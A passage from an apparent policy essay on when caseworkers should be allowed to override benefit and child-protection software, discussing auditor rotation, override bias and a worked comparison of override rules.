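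These principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on after two years is harder to capture but may have only just learned how the system works. Laux also notes that two overseers are too few to gain much from combining their judgments, and suggests adding a third. Berger and colleagues' procedure uses roughly this arrangement, with the AI as one of the three voters.

Laux supports much of Green's proposal but warns that written justifications can give an illusion of certainty when people disagree about what a fair result is. That objection is stronger when a decision has no agreed answer. An agency can test whether staff notice that a deposit is not income, but people may disagree about whether a child should leave home. For decisions like the second, rights of appeal and a mixed panel may protect people better than a test score. Green and Laux each argue for a way to design institutions,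 but neither reports a trial of the whole arrangement.

### Inconsistency and bias

Better review procedures usually give caseworkers more freedom to depart from the software, and they may use that freedom unfairly. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which defendants' age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from algorithmic sentencing advice. Race cannot be a legitimate reason for leniency, though age might be. Other research in the review found that some judges did better than the algorithm, so an average can hide both good and bad overrides.

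Software can be biased too, but that is a weak reply, since a biased caseworker could make its results worse. *Better Together?* offers a somewhat better reply. Workers with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children at similar rates to other low-scoring children. Its simulations also suggest that the algorithm alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the workers' decisions did. However, Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample, and the reductions in health disparities between groups were not statistically significant. The trial shows that discretion does not have to widen the gaps, but it is not strong evidence that discretion narrows them.

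An agency could also allow an override only if the caseworker identifies a relevant fact that the software did not have, or a circumstance that the rule did not provide for. A caseworker could cite an undertaker's invoice, for example, but not a feeling that the claimant seemed dishonest. Auditors could then measure the remaining inconsistency and bias by giving several caseworkers the same invented file, changing only the claimant's name or ethnicity.

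### When to allow an override

An agency could allow overrides in all cases, only in the citizen's favour, or only in defined exceptions. Suppose software makes 10,000 benefit decisions, underpaying 500 people by $1,000 each and overpaying another 500 by the same amount. Where the rule allows it, caseworkers fix 40 per cent of the errors but also wrongly change 1 per cent of the correct decisions, raising half of those payments by $1,000 and lowering the other half by $1,000. The defined exceptions cover 1,000 decisions, including 100 underpayments and 100 overpayments.

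| Rule | Wrong decisions left | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 1,000 | None |
| All cases | 690 | None |
| Only in the citizen's favour | 845 | $245,000 more |
| Only in defined exceptions | 928 | None |

Allowing overrides in all cases does best here, but it is optimistic to assume that caseworkers correct both kinds of error equally. People who receive too little complain, while those who receive too much usually don't, so spending would probably rise under this rule too. People might also hesitate to ask for a review that could reduce their payment. Equal treatment would depend heavily on whether caseworkers used their discretion in similar ways.

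An override that can only help the citizen, as in Australia's aged care bill, removes that fear. But it leaves overpayments in place, and people who argue well may gain more than people who don't. The rule also makes little sense when one person's gain is another's loss, as with a place in transitional housing. In child protection, it is unclear whom the override should favour, because a decision that pleases a parent may endanger a child.

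Defined exceptions make costs easier to predict and mean everyone on the list is treated alike, but they miss people whose circumstances nobody thought to list, as Australia's pathway for motor neurone disease does. An agency could add an open category for unforeseen cases and require a second official to approve each one. If the same circumstance kept appearing, the agency could add it to the list so that the next person would not need a special decision.
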